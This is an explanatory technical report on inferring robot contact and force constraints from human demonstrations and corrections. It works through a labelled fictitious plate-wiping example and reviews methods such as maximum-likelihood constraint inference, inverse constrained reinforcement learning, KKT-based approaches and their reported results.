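# Inferring acceptable contact constraints from human demonstrations and corrections

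## Contact, force limits and the evidence people give about them

A contact constraint limits what a robot may touch, where, when or how hard, and must hold throughout a task. A rule against collisions is enough for a robot that only moves through free space, but not for one that wipes, grinds, inserts pegs or massages a back, because those tasks require contact. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call a task contact-rich when success requires dynamic, sustained contact in which motion and force are tightly coupled. This excludes obstacle avoidance, as well as simple pick-and-place, where the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed. Engineers can write contact constraints by hand or use inverse constraint learning, which infers them from what people do, on the assumption that those people respected them.

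In this fictitious example, a robot arm wipes a ceramic plate with a cloth. The figures given for it below are also invented. The plate lies on a kitchen counter between a sponge and a wine glass. The cloth has to press on the plate to clean it, so this is task-required contact. Nobody minds if the arm pushes the sponge a few centimetres along the counter. If it touches the glass, however, the glass may fall and break. That is harmful contact, meaning contact that damages an object, hurts a person or goes against the wishes of the people concerned. A rule against all collisions would stop the arm from cleaning the plate, but with no rule it would eventually break a glass.

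### Why the same force can be fine in one place and harmful in another

A contact force has a normal component, which pushes straight into the surface, and a tangential component, which runs along it. When an arm wipes a plate, the normal force holds the cloth against the plate, and the tangential friction between them scrubs it. In the standard model of dry friction, which Modern Robotics' *Book Chapter* attributes to Coulomb, the friction that resists sliding is proportional to the normal force, so pressing harder also increases the tangential force on the plate.

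Suppose the plate needs 8 newtons of normal force, and the glass weighs 150 grams, stands on a foot of 3.5 cm radius, and meets the arm at its rim, 15 cm above the counter. If the foot does not slide first, a sideways push tips the glass once the force times its height above the counter exceeds the glass's weight times the foot's radius. That takes about a third of a newton, less than a twentieth of the force the plate needs.

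The area of contact also matters, because pressure is force divided by area. Eight newtons spread over 40 square centimetres of folded cloth give 2 kilopascals, but the same force through a 4-square-millimetre corner of a steel finger gives 2 megapascals, a thousand times as much, and may scratch the glaze. Duration matters too, because impulse, which is force added up over time, determines how fast a struck object moves off. A 40-newton knock lasting 5 milliseconds has the same impulse as a 2-newton push lasting a tenth of a second, though only the knock is likely to chip anything.

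At least in simulation, robots that exceed force limits usually do so briefly. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, scored simulated robots against force ceilings and found that in a typical run that exceeded a ceiling, the longest stretch above it lasted one control step in one set of tasks and four in another. They caution that their simulator smooths short impacts, which partly determines the sizes of the peaks. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe a force limit as an envelope over time, with bounds on magnitude, rate of change and impulse that may differ by region and by phase of the task.

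Robots usually sense all this through a force/torque sensor at the wrist, which measures a wrench, meaning the three forces and three torques acting at a point. The measured wrench is the sum of all the loads on the sensor. Xiang (2024), in *Dynamics of a Single Rigid Body*, sets an exercise in which a 0.5 kg hand holds a 0.1 kg apple below such a sensor. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the sensor carries 6 newtons, and that force alone doesn't show how much comes from the apple and how much from the hand. If the cloth presses on the plate while a finger grazes the glass, the sensor also measures one combined wrench, and the finger's third of a newton is easy to miss beside the cloth's eight.

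Positions are a poor substitute for forces in contact tasks. If the arm and plate together give way by one millimetre for every 20 newtons, a one-millimetre error in the plate's height changes the pressing force by 20 newtons. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can reason about contact safety in position space alone. This matters for the whole subject because researchers have tested much of constraint learning on positions and speeds.

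### Rewards, constraints and penalties

At each moment the robot is in a state *s* (its joint angles, the places of the objects, the sensor reading) and takes an action *a*. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The reward *r* is a number for how well the run does the task, such as the share of the plate that comes clean less a little for time taken. The constraint enters through a second number, the cost *c*, which counts what must not happen. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two into a constrained decision problem. Without a term they add to favour randomness in the policy, it reads:

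$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the runs that the policy produces, γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later steps, and ε is the budget. Let *c* be 1 when the arm touches the glass and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 0.01, and ignoring the discount, the policy may touch the glass about once in a hundred runs. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint because some runs may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. A hard constraint sets the budget to the lowest possible cost, normally zero. Because costs cannot be negative, the average can be zero only if the arm never touches the glass.

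The definition of the cost matters as much as the budget. If *c* is the contact force, the budget limits the total force summed over a run, so a policy can offset one large spike with gentle wiping elsewhere. To cap the peak, *c* should be 1 whenever the force exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, with a budget of zero. Liu and colleagues also allow a cost on the whole trajectory, which suits quantities such as peak force that can't be written as a sum over steps.

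A common simplification is to replace the constraint with a penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose touching the glass is penalized 2 points, and a shorter path that touches it saves time worth 3. The best policy then takes the shorter path and touches the glass. Raising the penalty to 4 prevents this, but only until someone increases the reward for speed enough that the time saved is worth more than 4.

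Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general objection that a fixed penalty coefficient sets a rate of exchange between the task and the requirement, but not a level that the system must meet. Their worked example shows that sometimes no coefficient gives the right answer. The problem is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, subject to sin *x* ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The example isn't about robots, but one can read *x* as how hard the arm presses, cos *x* as the dirt left over and sin *x* as the load on the plate. The right answer is to press exactly up to the limit, at *x* = arcsin ε. If we minimise cos *x* + λ sin *x* instead, the answer is π/2 (full force, regardless of the limit) for every λ below 1, and 0 (no pressing) for every λ above 1. This is because the penalised curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of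 the range and never at the limit.

In convex problems the difficulty goes away if one knows the right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for what is only a preference, and they exempt penalties on only the excess over the limit from their criticism. But as *CSPO* (2026) notes, a smooth penalty of that kind generally matches the constraint exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients can make learning noisy and the resulting behaviour too cautious. These points come from the mathematics of optimisation, and applying them to contact rests on argument. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that, when one solves the constrained problem, a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

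### What people's behaviour leaves on record

The formula takes *c* and ε as given, but for the glass, somebody has to supply them. People provide evidence about them mostly through demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task. How much a demonstration reveals about force depends on how the person gave it.

A person can demonstrate the task by wiping the plate by hand in front of a camera. This preserves the skill well, but *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) points out that images do not measure interaction forces directly and that the hand often hides the point of contact. A sensor in the tool or a tactile glove can supply the missing information. Remote control is more convenient but often provides worse evidence about force. According to *A Visuo-Tactile Data Collection System with Haptic Feedback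 for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (2026), controllers that transmit only motion keep the operator from feeling contact forces, which prevents fine adjustment of force. *Input-gated Bilateral Teleoperation* (2025) notes that without adequate force feedback, the recorded forces are hard to reproduce consistently. An operator who cannot feel the plate may press with 5 newtons on one pass and 15 on the next, without intending either as a judgment of how much force the plate can withstand.

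The third way is to take hold of the arm and guide it. The person then feels the contact through the robot, and *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) says this method records wrenches more representative of real forceful work than remote control does. Recording them requires a sensor, and Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) did not use one in *How to Train Your Robots?*. They compared hand-guiding with two kinds of remote control on a real arm, using 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks. Policies trained on the hand-guided data did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but fell behind at pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle, the only task that needed strong contact force. Li and colleagues had recorded positions and replayed them, and an arm sent to a recorded position may stop short when something pushes back. The missing force data is an even greater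 problem for inferring a force limit. They add that most existing manipulation datasets come from remote control with a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse, a kind of desktop joystick.

People also react to what a robot does. They push it off course (a correction), stop it or take over (an intervention), tell it something, or rate what they saw. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. That set is often unstated, so whoever interprets the input has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

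| Evidence | What the person chose from | On the kitchen counter | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | She wipes the plate and passes 6 cm from the glass | Whether she avoided the glass or had no reason to go nearer |
| Correction | Every displacement of the arm at that moment | She pushes the wrist 3 cm away from the glass | How near would still have been acceptable |
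| Intervention | Stopping the arm or letting it carry on | She presses the stop button as the arm swings right | Which part of the coming motion was the bad one |
| Spoken instruction | Everything she could have said instead | "Keep off the glass" | Whether the cloth may brush it, and how hard |
| Comparison or rating | Two runs, or approval and disapproval | She prefers the run that moved the sponge | Which difference between the runs decided it |

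Jeon and colleagues built this scheme to learn rewards and illustrate it with a simulated agent navigating around a rug. This report extends it to contact constraints by argument. People can easily specify a force as a number only in speech, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, "do not exceed 5 N on cable". A robot must still identify the cable in the scene and convert the sentence into a force limit for that region.

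### Too loose and too tight

A constraint learned from such evidence can contain permissive errors, which allow harmful contact, or conservative errors, which forbid acceptable contact. A permissive error may let the arm nudge the glass or lean on the plate hard enough to crack it. With a conservative error, the arm may avoid the sponge as it would the glass, leaving a dirty strip on the side where the sponge lies, or stop pressing at 3 newtons when the plate needs 8.

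A single learned rule can be too strict and too permissive at once. Suppose a method concludes that no contact may exceed 5 newtons. That is too little force to clean the plate and about fifteen times what it takes to tip the glass. Raising or lowering the limit reduces one error but worsens the other, and can't remove both, because the rule doesn't depend on which object the arm is touching.

The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A dirty plate is visible after the first run, whereas a permissive limit does no visible harm until the arm happens to use the freedom it gives. Success rates do not reveal this error. Fan and colleagues ran eighteen robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks, and the fifteen that succeeded more than 90% of the time still broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. Those percentages depend on the benchmark's thresholds. For instance,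 it counts a bystander object as disturbed after 5 millimetres of movement, so moving the harmless sponge that far would be a violation. A small trial on a real arm, scored from video, had a similar result, with 4 of the 26 successful runs unsafe.

### Why imitation does not supply a limit

The policies in that benchmark are vision-language-action policies, now a common way to build general-purpose robots. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy as a neural network that takes in camera images, joint readings and an instruction in words, and outputs a motion command, typically a small displacement of the hand. The network learns mainly by imitation. In the basic version, training minimises the average squared difference between the network's action and the demonstrator's in the same state (Tsuji and colleagues).

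That measure contains no cost and no budget, so a millimetre of error towards the glass counts as much as a millimetre away from it. If every demonstrator kept clear of the glass, the network will tend to keep clear too, but only because it is copying the data, and small errors can add up until the arm is somewhere no demonstrator ever took it. Huang and colleagues conclude that even a well-trained policy of this kind cannot guarantee safe execution, and they add a separate filter after it to alter unsafe commands. Others train the policy further with safety in the objective. This helps, but *VLSA* (2025) notes that safety then typically enters as a penalty on the reward, which means that enough clean plates can again make up for a broken glass.

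Policies that succeed more often at a task do not seem to respect force limits more often. Fan and colleagues compared five policies on simulated kitchen tasks. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs that kept every applicable safety rule stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. They suggest, but did not test separately, that this is because training minimises errors in action or end position and ignores contact force.

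## How avoided contact reveals a constraint

Suppose the arm has finished wiping and must carry the cloth to a rinsing bowl at the far end of the counter. It can get there in 2 seconds along a route that brushes the wine glass, in 3 seconds by pushing the sponge aside, or in 5 seconds by going around both. A person guides the arm to the bowl by hand five times and pushes the sponge aside each time. She says nothing about the glass, but an observer can still guess that it is off limits, because the route that brushes it would have saved a second on each run.

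The route past the glass is a counterfactual trajectory, one that the demonstrator could have taken but did not. Using such trajectories as evidence is attractive for contact tasks because the robot can learn to avoid the glass without anyone having to break one.

### The argument and its premises

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, set out this reasoning for robots that plan their own motions. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, credit them with the first study of how to infer forbidden states this way. With its premises spelled out, the argument is:

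1. The demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward, and the observer knows what it is.
2. She does nearly as well as anyone could within the constraint.
3. She respects the constraint.
4. A trajectory with a higher reward was open to her, and she did not take it.
5. So something on that trajectory breaks the constraint.

On the counter, let the reward be minus the time in seconds. The three routes then score −2, −3 and −5.

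Each premise can fail in an ordinary kitchen. Suppose she also wants the sponge at the far end of the counter and would spend 2 seconds to get it there. Pushing it then scores −1, which beats the glass route even without a constraint, and an observer who counts only time would wrongly infer that touching the glass is forbidden. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is known. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) instead learned a reward from people walking across an empty space, then observed how people walked with an obstacle there. At the counter, one could similarly record the demonstrator with the glass put away and see whether she takes the straight route.

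She may also be slower than she needs to be. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance δ, which here means that a demonstration may take up to 1 + δ times as long as the fastest route the constraint permits. With δ at 0.25, the fastest permitted route takes at least 3/1.25 = 2.4 seconds, so the 2-second route must break the constraint. With δ at 0.5, the fastest permitted route might take only 2 seconds, so the demonstration no longer shows that the glass route breaks the constraint. An operator who controls the arm remotely and can't feel the contact probably needs a large δ, which weakens the inference.

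If a demonstrator brushes a glass on one run and the glass happens to stay upright, the recording counts as proof that brushing it is allowed. Demonstrations that were safe by chance therefore weaken the inference more than clumsy ones do.

The better route must also have been physically possible. Chou and colleagues count an untaken trajectory as evidence only if it obeys the robot's dynamics, stays within its control limits, and has the right start and goal. If the observer's model allows motions that the demonstrator can't make, physical limits look like prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry accept this and call both constraints. In their example of a car, the constraints include the speed limit and any acceleration that the engine can't produce. But treating the two alike could restrict a robot unnecessarily. If a person demonstrates with her own hand and her wrist doesn't bend far enough to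 reach over the glass, a robot with a more flexible wrist may learn that reaching over the glass is forbidden.

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that something on the untaken trajectory is forbidden. The glass route also crosses the plate's rim and a stretch of bare counter, so we can't tell which contact is the problem. Chou and colleagues measure this ambiguity by counting the constraints that remain possible. A counter divided into 10 cells, each allowed or forbidden, has 1,024 possible constraints. If the untaken trajectory passes through 5 of the cells between its ends, it excludes only the 32 constraints that allow all five. If it differs from the demonstration in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden, which excludes 512 constraints. Chou and colleagues therefore generate many of their alternatives by changing only a short stretch of the demonstration.

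To combine the evidence, the method assigns each cell a 0 if it is allowed or a 1 if it is forbidden. The cells on a demonstration must add up to 0, and the cells on each better, untaken trajectory must add up to at least 1. A solver searches for an assignment that meets all these conditions. If each of the three routes has one cell, the solver must allow the sponge and forbid the glass. It can allow or forbid the detour, because the detour is slower than what she did and she had no reason to take it.

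Chou and colleagues allow the cells to represent any known feature of the motion, not only places, and contact force could be one such feature. Suppose the demonstrator always wipes a plate with 8 newtons although 12 would clean it in fewer strokes. If the observer knows that she cares only about finishing quickly, it can infer that something about the harder strokes is forbidden. But pressing hard is tiring, and if the reward leaves out her effort, the observer will mistake her comfort limit for a limit on the plate. This extension to force rests on reasoning rather than experimental results.

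### Which constraint makes the behaviour most likely?

Scobee and Sastry replaced the strict logic with probabilities. They assume a demonstrator who usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of a trajectory ξ under a constraint *C* is then its exponentiated reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory that *C* allows:

$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } C \text{ allows } \xi,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

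Here *R* is the total reward of a trajectory and β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect optimiser. If the demonstrations are independent, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. If all constraints are also equally plausible beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable constraint is the one that maximises this product.

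On the counter, with β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 0.135 for the glass route, 0.050 for the sponge and 0.007 for the detour. They add up to 0.192. Without a constraint, the demonstrator therefore pushes the sponge with probability 0.050/0.192, or about 0.26, and does so five times running with probability 0.26⁵, or about 0.0012. Forbidding a route removes its term from the sum:

| What the constraint forbids | Probability of pushing the sponge once | Probability of doing so five times |
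|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.0012 |
| The detour | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| The glass | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The glass and the detour | 1 | 1 |
| The sponge | 0 | 0 |

The numerator stays the same as long as the constraint allows every demonstration. The likelihood therefore depends only on the sum *Z*, and the best constraint removes the most probability from behaviour that was expected but not seen. Without a constraint, the glass route would account for 71% of all runs and the detour for less than 4%, so ruling out the glass route greatly increases the likelihood.

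The two rows before the last show that the likelihood is highest when everything the demonstrator did not do is forbidden, including a harmless detour. As Scobee and Sastry point out, this happens whenever the method can forbid any set of states and actions. A robot that learned such a constraint could only repeat the recordings, and would have to stop if someone left a bowl on the demonstrated path. This problem does not arise in the strict argument, where worse routes are not treated as evidence. Once we assume that the demonstrator can make mistakes, the absence of a particular mistake also becomes weak evidence of a constraint.

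The five demonstrations favour forbidding the glass over forbidding nothing by about 450 to 1, but they favour also forbidding the detour by less than 2 to 1. If we assume beforehand that each extra constraint makes a set ten times less likely, forbidding the glass is still favoured by 45 to 1, but also forbidding the detour is not. Scobee and Sastry discuss a preference for small constraints like this, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. They instead add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. After *i* steps, this greedy method has removed at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best set of *i* constraints could remove, a fraction that never falls below about 63%.

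Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when another one would not bring the predicted behaviour much closer to the recorded behaviour. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. In the kitchen case, it is minus the logarithm of the probability of pushing the sponge once. Forbidding the glass lowers the divergence from 1.35 to 0.13, and forbidding the detour lowers it to zero. A threshold of 0.2 would stop the method in time, but the threshold of 0.1 that they chose for their own experiments would let it forbid the detour as well.

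They base the rule on this divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but that is also a drawback. If she pushed the sponge fifty times without ever taking the detour, the divergences would be the same as after five. Yet with only the glass forbidden, the model gives fifty pushes without the detour a probability of about 0.002, so the detour's absence would now be real evidence that something is wrong with it (or with the model).

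The result also depends on β. If we triple it, the evidence against the glass rises from 450 to 1 to about 4 million to 1, and the evidence against the detour almost vanishes. If she chose at random, the same five runs would count more strongly against the detour than they do at β = 1. We therefore have to know how careful the demonstrator was before we can interpret her choices.

Scobee and Sastry tried the method in a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. In the grid, 100 demonstrations were enough to recover most of the constraints. The method missed a ban on one diagonal move that led away from the goal, because nobody would have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of them were false. In the walking data, the method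 found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but missed some of its cells and forbade three free ones. The walking test involved no force, and the method marked floor cells about 30 centimetres wide, which is too coarse to distinguish a brush against a glass from a near miss.

### Replacing the list of constraints with a neural network

The greedy method picks from a finite list, which is impractical when a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network ζ that takes a state and an action and outputs a number near 1 if that pair is allowed and near 0 if not. They train it to maximise the same likelihood. Listing every allowed trajectory is no longer possible, so they estimate the sum *Z* from trajectories that a policy produces under the current version of the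 constraint.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the policy learns to maximise reward without doing what ζ currently forbids. Then training raises ζ on the demonstrated trajectories and lowers it on the policy's. On the counter, the first policy would mostly take the glass route, so ζ would fall there. The next would mostly push the sponge, as the demonstrator did, and the two adjustments would nearly cancel. Another term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, which favours constraints that forbid little. This term has the same purpose as the stopping rule, and someone has to choose its strength.

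Anwar and colleagues tested this on a small grid and on two simulated walking robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. Running backwards was easier for both robots, and the hidden constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. Policies trained with the learned constraints did as well as the expert. A variant of GAIL, an established imitation method, also did as well as the expert, but a plain classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's did much worse.

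The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned on the Ant to other robots. A point-like robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs both reached expert level with the constraint learned by likelihood. With the constraints from the other two methods, they never broke the rule but earned less than robots that ignored it, which suggests that those constraints forbade far too much. A constraint can look correct on the robot it was learned from and still wrongly forbid a lot. In the kitchen, such errors might appear only when the robot gets a larger plate.

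Neither robot had a limit on contact force. Their feet hit a simulated floor at every step, but the constraint applied only to the body's position. The method also requires a simulator where the policy can try forbidden trajectories during training. This is harmless when the policy is only forbidden to cross a line on the floor. For contact forces, the simulator would also have to predict what happens when a finger touches a glass.

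### Reading a limit off the demonstration itself

Another family of methods uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that normally hold at the best solution to a constrained problem. If a demonstration is the best solution, it must satisfy these equations, and one can solve them for the constraint. These methods do not need a collection of alternative routes.

Suppose the reward for pressing on the plate with force *F* is −(*F* − 12)²/2. The reward rises with force up to 12 newtons, beyond which the extra effort outweighs the cleaning benefit. The demonstrator presses with 8 newtons. We suspect a force limit *F* ≤ θ and want to find θ.

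1. She respects the limit, so θ is at least 8.
2. We give the limit a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative. It is the rate at which her reward would rise if someone loosened the limit.
3. At the best point, the pull of the reward and the resistance of the limit balance. The reward's slope at 8 newtons is 12 − 8 = 4, so λ = 4.
4. The product λ(*F* − θ) must be zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. Either the multiplier is zero or she is pressing exactly at the limit, and since λ is 4, θ must be 8.

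If she had pressed with 12 newtons, the slope and the multiplier would both be zero, and θ could be anything from 12 newtons upwards. The method can locate a constraint only if it is active, meaning that she would do better without it. The calculation also returns a limit of 8 newtons if the observer has the wrong reward and effort already outweighs the benefit at that force. The robot would then not press harder on baked-on food, even though nobody would mind if it did.

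For a whole trajectory, the conditions must hold at every moment, and the robot's dynamics enter too. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state the general form. In the notation of states *s* and actions *a*, it is:

$$\nabla_{(s,a)}\Big[-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t \nu_t^{\top}\big(s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\big)+\sum_t \lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=0$$

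$$c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t)=0$$

The function *f* predicts the next state, and the multipliers ν make the trajectory follow it. The cost *c* is now zero or negative where contact is acceptable; for a force limit it would be *F* − θ. To find an unknown θ, a solver searches for values of θ and the multipliers that bring the first line as close to zero as possible while the second line holds exactly. Complementary slackness introduces an either-or choice at each moment, which makes the search a mixed-integer program. Such programs can be solved exactly and efficiently when the constraint has few unknown numbers.

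This can require very little data. Zhang and colleagues used a single expert trajectory for each of four simulated robots, and from it learned both the dynamics and one unknown number in the constraint. For a quadcopter, they recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly. For a swimming robot, they found 0.0484 instead of 0.04, which makes the obstacle's radius 10% too large. HalfCheetah and the Ant both had a true limit at position −3. The estimate for HalfCheetah was −2.98, but for the Ant it was −2.05, a conservative error that they link to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. An earlier method, ICSDICE, was given additional data and the same form of constraint, but it estimated −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for the Ant, the latter a permissive error.

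The KKT conditions also hold at a local optimum, where no small change would improve the trajectory, so the demonstrator need not have found the best of all routes. For the same reason, the conditions can fail to reveal that she is avoiding the glass. If her route past the sponge is the best one in its neighbourhood and runs well clear of the glass, every multiplier for the glass is zero, and the glass has no effect on the equations. The likelihood method reveals the avoidance because it compares routes that lie far apart.

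Contact poses a further difficulty for the KKT approach, which normally assumes smooth, known dynamics. The force on a finger is zero until the finger touches the glass and then rises abruptly, so the slopes in the equations change suddenly at contact. None of the four robots had a constraint on force, and their results do not show how well the method works with such sudden changes.

### Deciding which states on an untaken route are forbidden

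The glass and sponge routes both begin above the plate. A method that marks every state on the glass route as forbidden and every state on the sponge route as allowed therefore marks the states they share as both. Peng and Billard argue that Anwar and colleagues' training has this conflict and can forbid states the demonstrator visited.

The method borrows from positive-unlabeled learning, a way of training a classifier when only some examples are labeled, all of them positive. Demonstrated states are labeled positive, meaning allowed, while states from the robot's own policy are unlabeled because a better route is likely to contain both allowed and forbidden states. In each round, the method keeps the policy's trajectories only if their reward is high compared with the demonstration's. It then measures how far each state on these trajectories lies from the nearest demonstrated states (usually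 the single nearest). States farther away than a threshold *d* count as reliably infeasible. A neural network learns to separate these from the demonstrated states, and the policy adapts. The method also stores infeasible states from earlier rounds so that later training does not erase what the network learned from them.

Suppose the glass route follows the demonstrated route for its first 20 centimetres and then swings up to 12 centimetres away from it. With *d* at 5 centimetres, only the outer part of the swing counts as forbidden, and the shared part stays unlabeled. With *d* at 15 centimetres, no part of the route counts as forbidden, so the glass is treated as allowed. With *d* at zero, nearly every place the demonstrator did not visit is forbidden. Peng and Billard say that choosing the threshold can be tricky, and that some such choice is generally inevitable because infinitely many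 constraints fit the data. When a demonstration runs close to the true boundary, a threshold can also leave a strip beside it unexplored, so they add the state from each trajectory that is closest to those already marked.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with demonstrations from trained agents or controllers instead of people:

- In a flat reaching task with an obstacle made of two ellipses, 4 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.12 were enough for policies that almost never broke the constraint.
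- A three-dimensional version had tall cylinders, 10 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.03. The policy broke the constraint in 0.47% of steps.
- A third task limited the speed of the hand, with 30 demonstrations. The policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, against 28.1% for the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues.
- HalfCheetah again had to stay in front of position −3. The method located the forbidden region better than the three alternatives but came second on safety.

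These safety figures are good partly because the learned constraints forbid too much. In the task with the cylinders, they covered 94% of the truly forbidden region, but only 48% of what they forbade was truly forbidden. Giving obstacles twice the necessary room is acceptable when a hand only has to reach a point, but may not be when it has to press on a plate. The constraints would still allow the demonstrated 8 newtons, but might forbid the 10 that a dirtier plate needs.

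In HalfCheetah, the state mixes positions, angles and speeds, so distance between states has no natural unit. Peng and Billard rescaled every quantity to the same spread. They then guessed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were infeasible, which gave a threshold of 2.6, so the size of the inferred infeasible region depended largely on that guess.

Rescaling would be risky for contact force. If an arm spends half its time pressing with 8 newtons and half in free air, its force readings have a standard deviation of 4 newtons. The third of a newton that tips the glass is then 0.08 standard deviations from no contact, so close that the method could tell the two apart only if the state also recorded which object the arm was touching. Peng and Billard constrained positions and speeds and did not test force, although they mention that people may keep a different distance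 from glass than from metal.

### Generating the untaken trajectories in a learned model

Every method that compares trajectories needs a source of alternatives. Chou and colleagues calculate them from known dynamics, while Anwar and colleagues and Peng and Billard generate them by running a policy through trial and error. The earlier ICSDICE method works from a fixed set of recordings, some of which must come from robots that may have broken the constraint. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting such recordings for the constraint learner, so their Counterfactual KKT generates the alternatives in a model learned only from safe demonstrations.

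A neural network first learns from the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. The method then takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, creates 64 variations by adding random noise to the actions, and uses the network to predict where each would lead. It scores each variation by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still available afterwards. Without this estimate, a variation could score well by moving the arm quickly into a corner from which it could not reach the bowl. If a variation scores higher than the demonstrator's actions, scored with the same network, the method treats it as forbidden.

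Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct under ideal conditions. Suppose a variation scores higher and breaks no constraint during its 24 steps. Following it and then continuing in the best permitted way would give a permitted trajectory better than the demonstration. If the demonstration was the best possible, no such trajectory exists, so the variation must break the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes a perfect demonstrator, perfect predictions and a perfect estimate of future reward. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly, so they checked the selected variations against the true constraints and found that between 92% and 100% broke them. In HalfCheetah, none did so on the first step and 83% were in violation by the last, so the method has to look several steps ahead.

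These variations show which behaviour is suspicious but locate the boundary poorly, so a second part of the training applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues trained on them directly, the calculation failed for two robots and performance fell sharply for the others. They instead use an approximation that treats each step separately, with multipliers that depend on the current estimate of the constraint.

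The main experiment used five tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The constraint learner received 50,000 steps of expert data, and ICSDICE received another 200,000 that could include violations. The table gives the resulting policies' violations and how much of the additional data the true and learned constraints would allow.

| Task | Constrained quantity | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, Counterfactual KKT | Truly allowed | Allowed by Counterfactual KKT |
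|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | Horizontal position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Policies trained with Counterfactual KKT violated the constraints less often than those trained with ICSDICE on all five, although the results varied widely between runs on the last three. The learned constraints also allowed less than the true ones on all five, so part of the method's safety comes from being too strict. But strictness can't explain everything, since the policies still violated the constraints dozens of times per thousand steps on HalfCheetah and Walker. For the hopping robot, the learned constraint ranked forbidden states above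 allowed ones only slightly better than chance. It allowed about half as much as it should have, including some states it should have forbidden.

Removing one part of the training at a time shows what each contributes. With the invented variations alone, the learned constraint rejected all the additional steps, and the robots' returns collapsed. With the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. For the Ant with a speed limit, it allowed 99% of steps, when the correct figure was 77%. The likelihood method had the same trade-off between forbidding everything unseen and forbidding too little. Here the balance depends on the relative weights of the two parts, and Zhang and colleagues list having to set these weights for each environment as a limitation.

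In four simulated mazes, the method also located forbidden regions better than two alternatives. The overlap between learned and true regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method. However, the comparison marked the worst-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden for every method, so it tested how well the methods located the regions but not how well they estimated their size.

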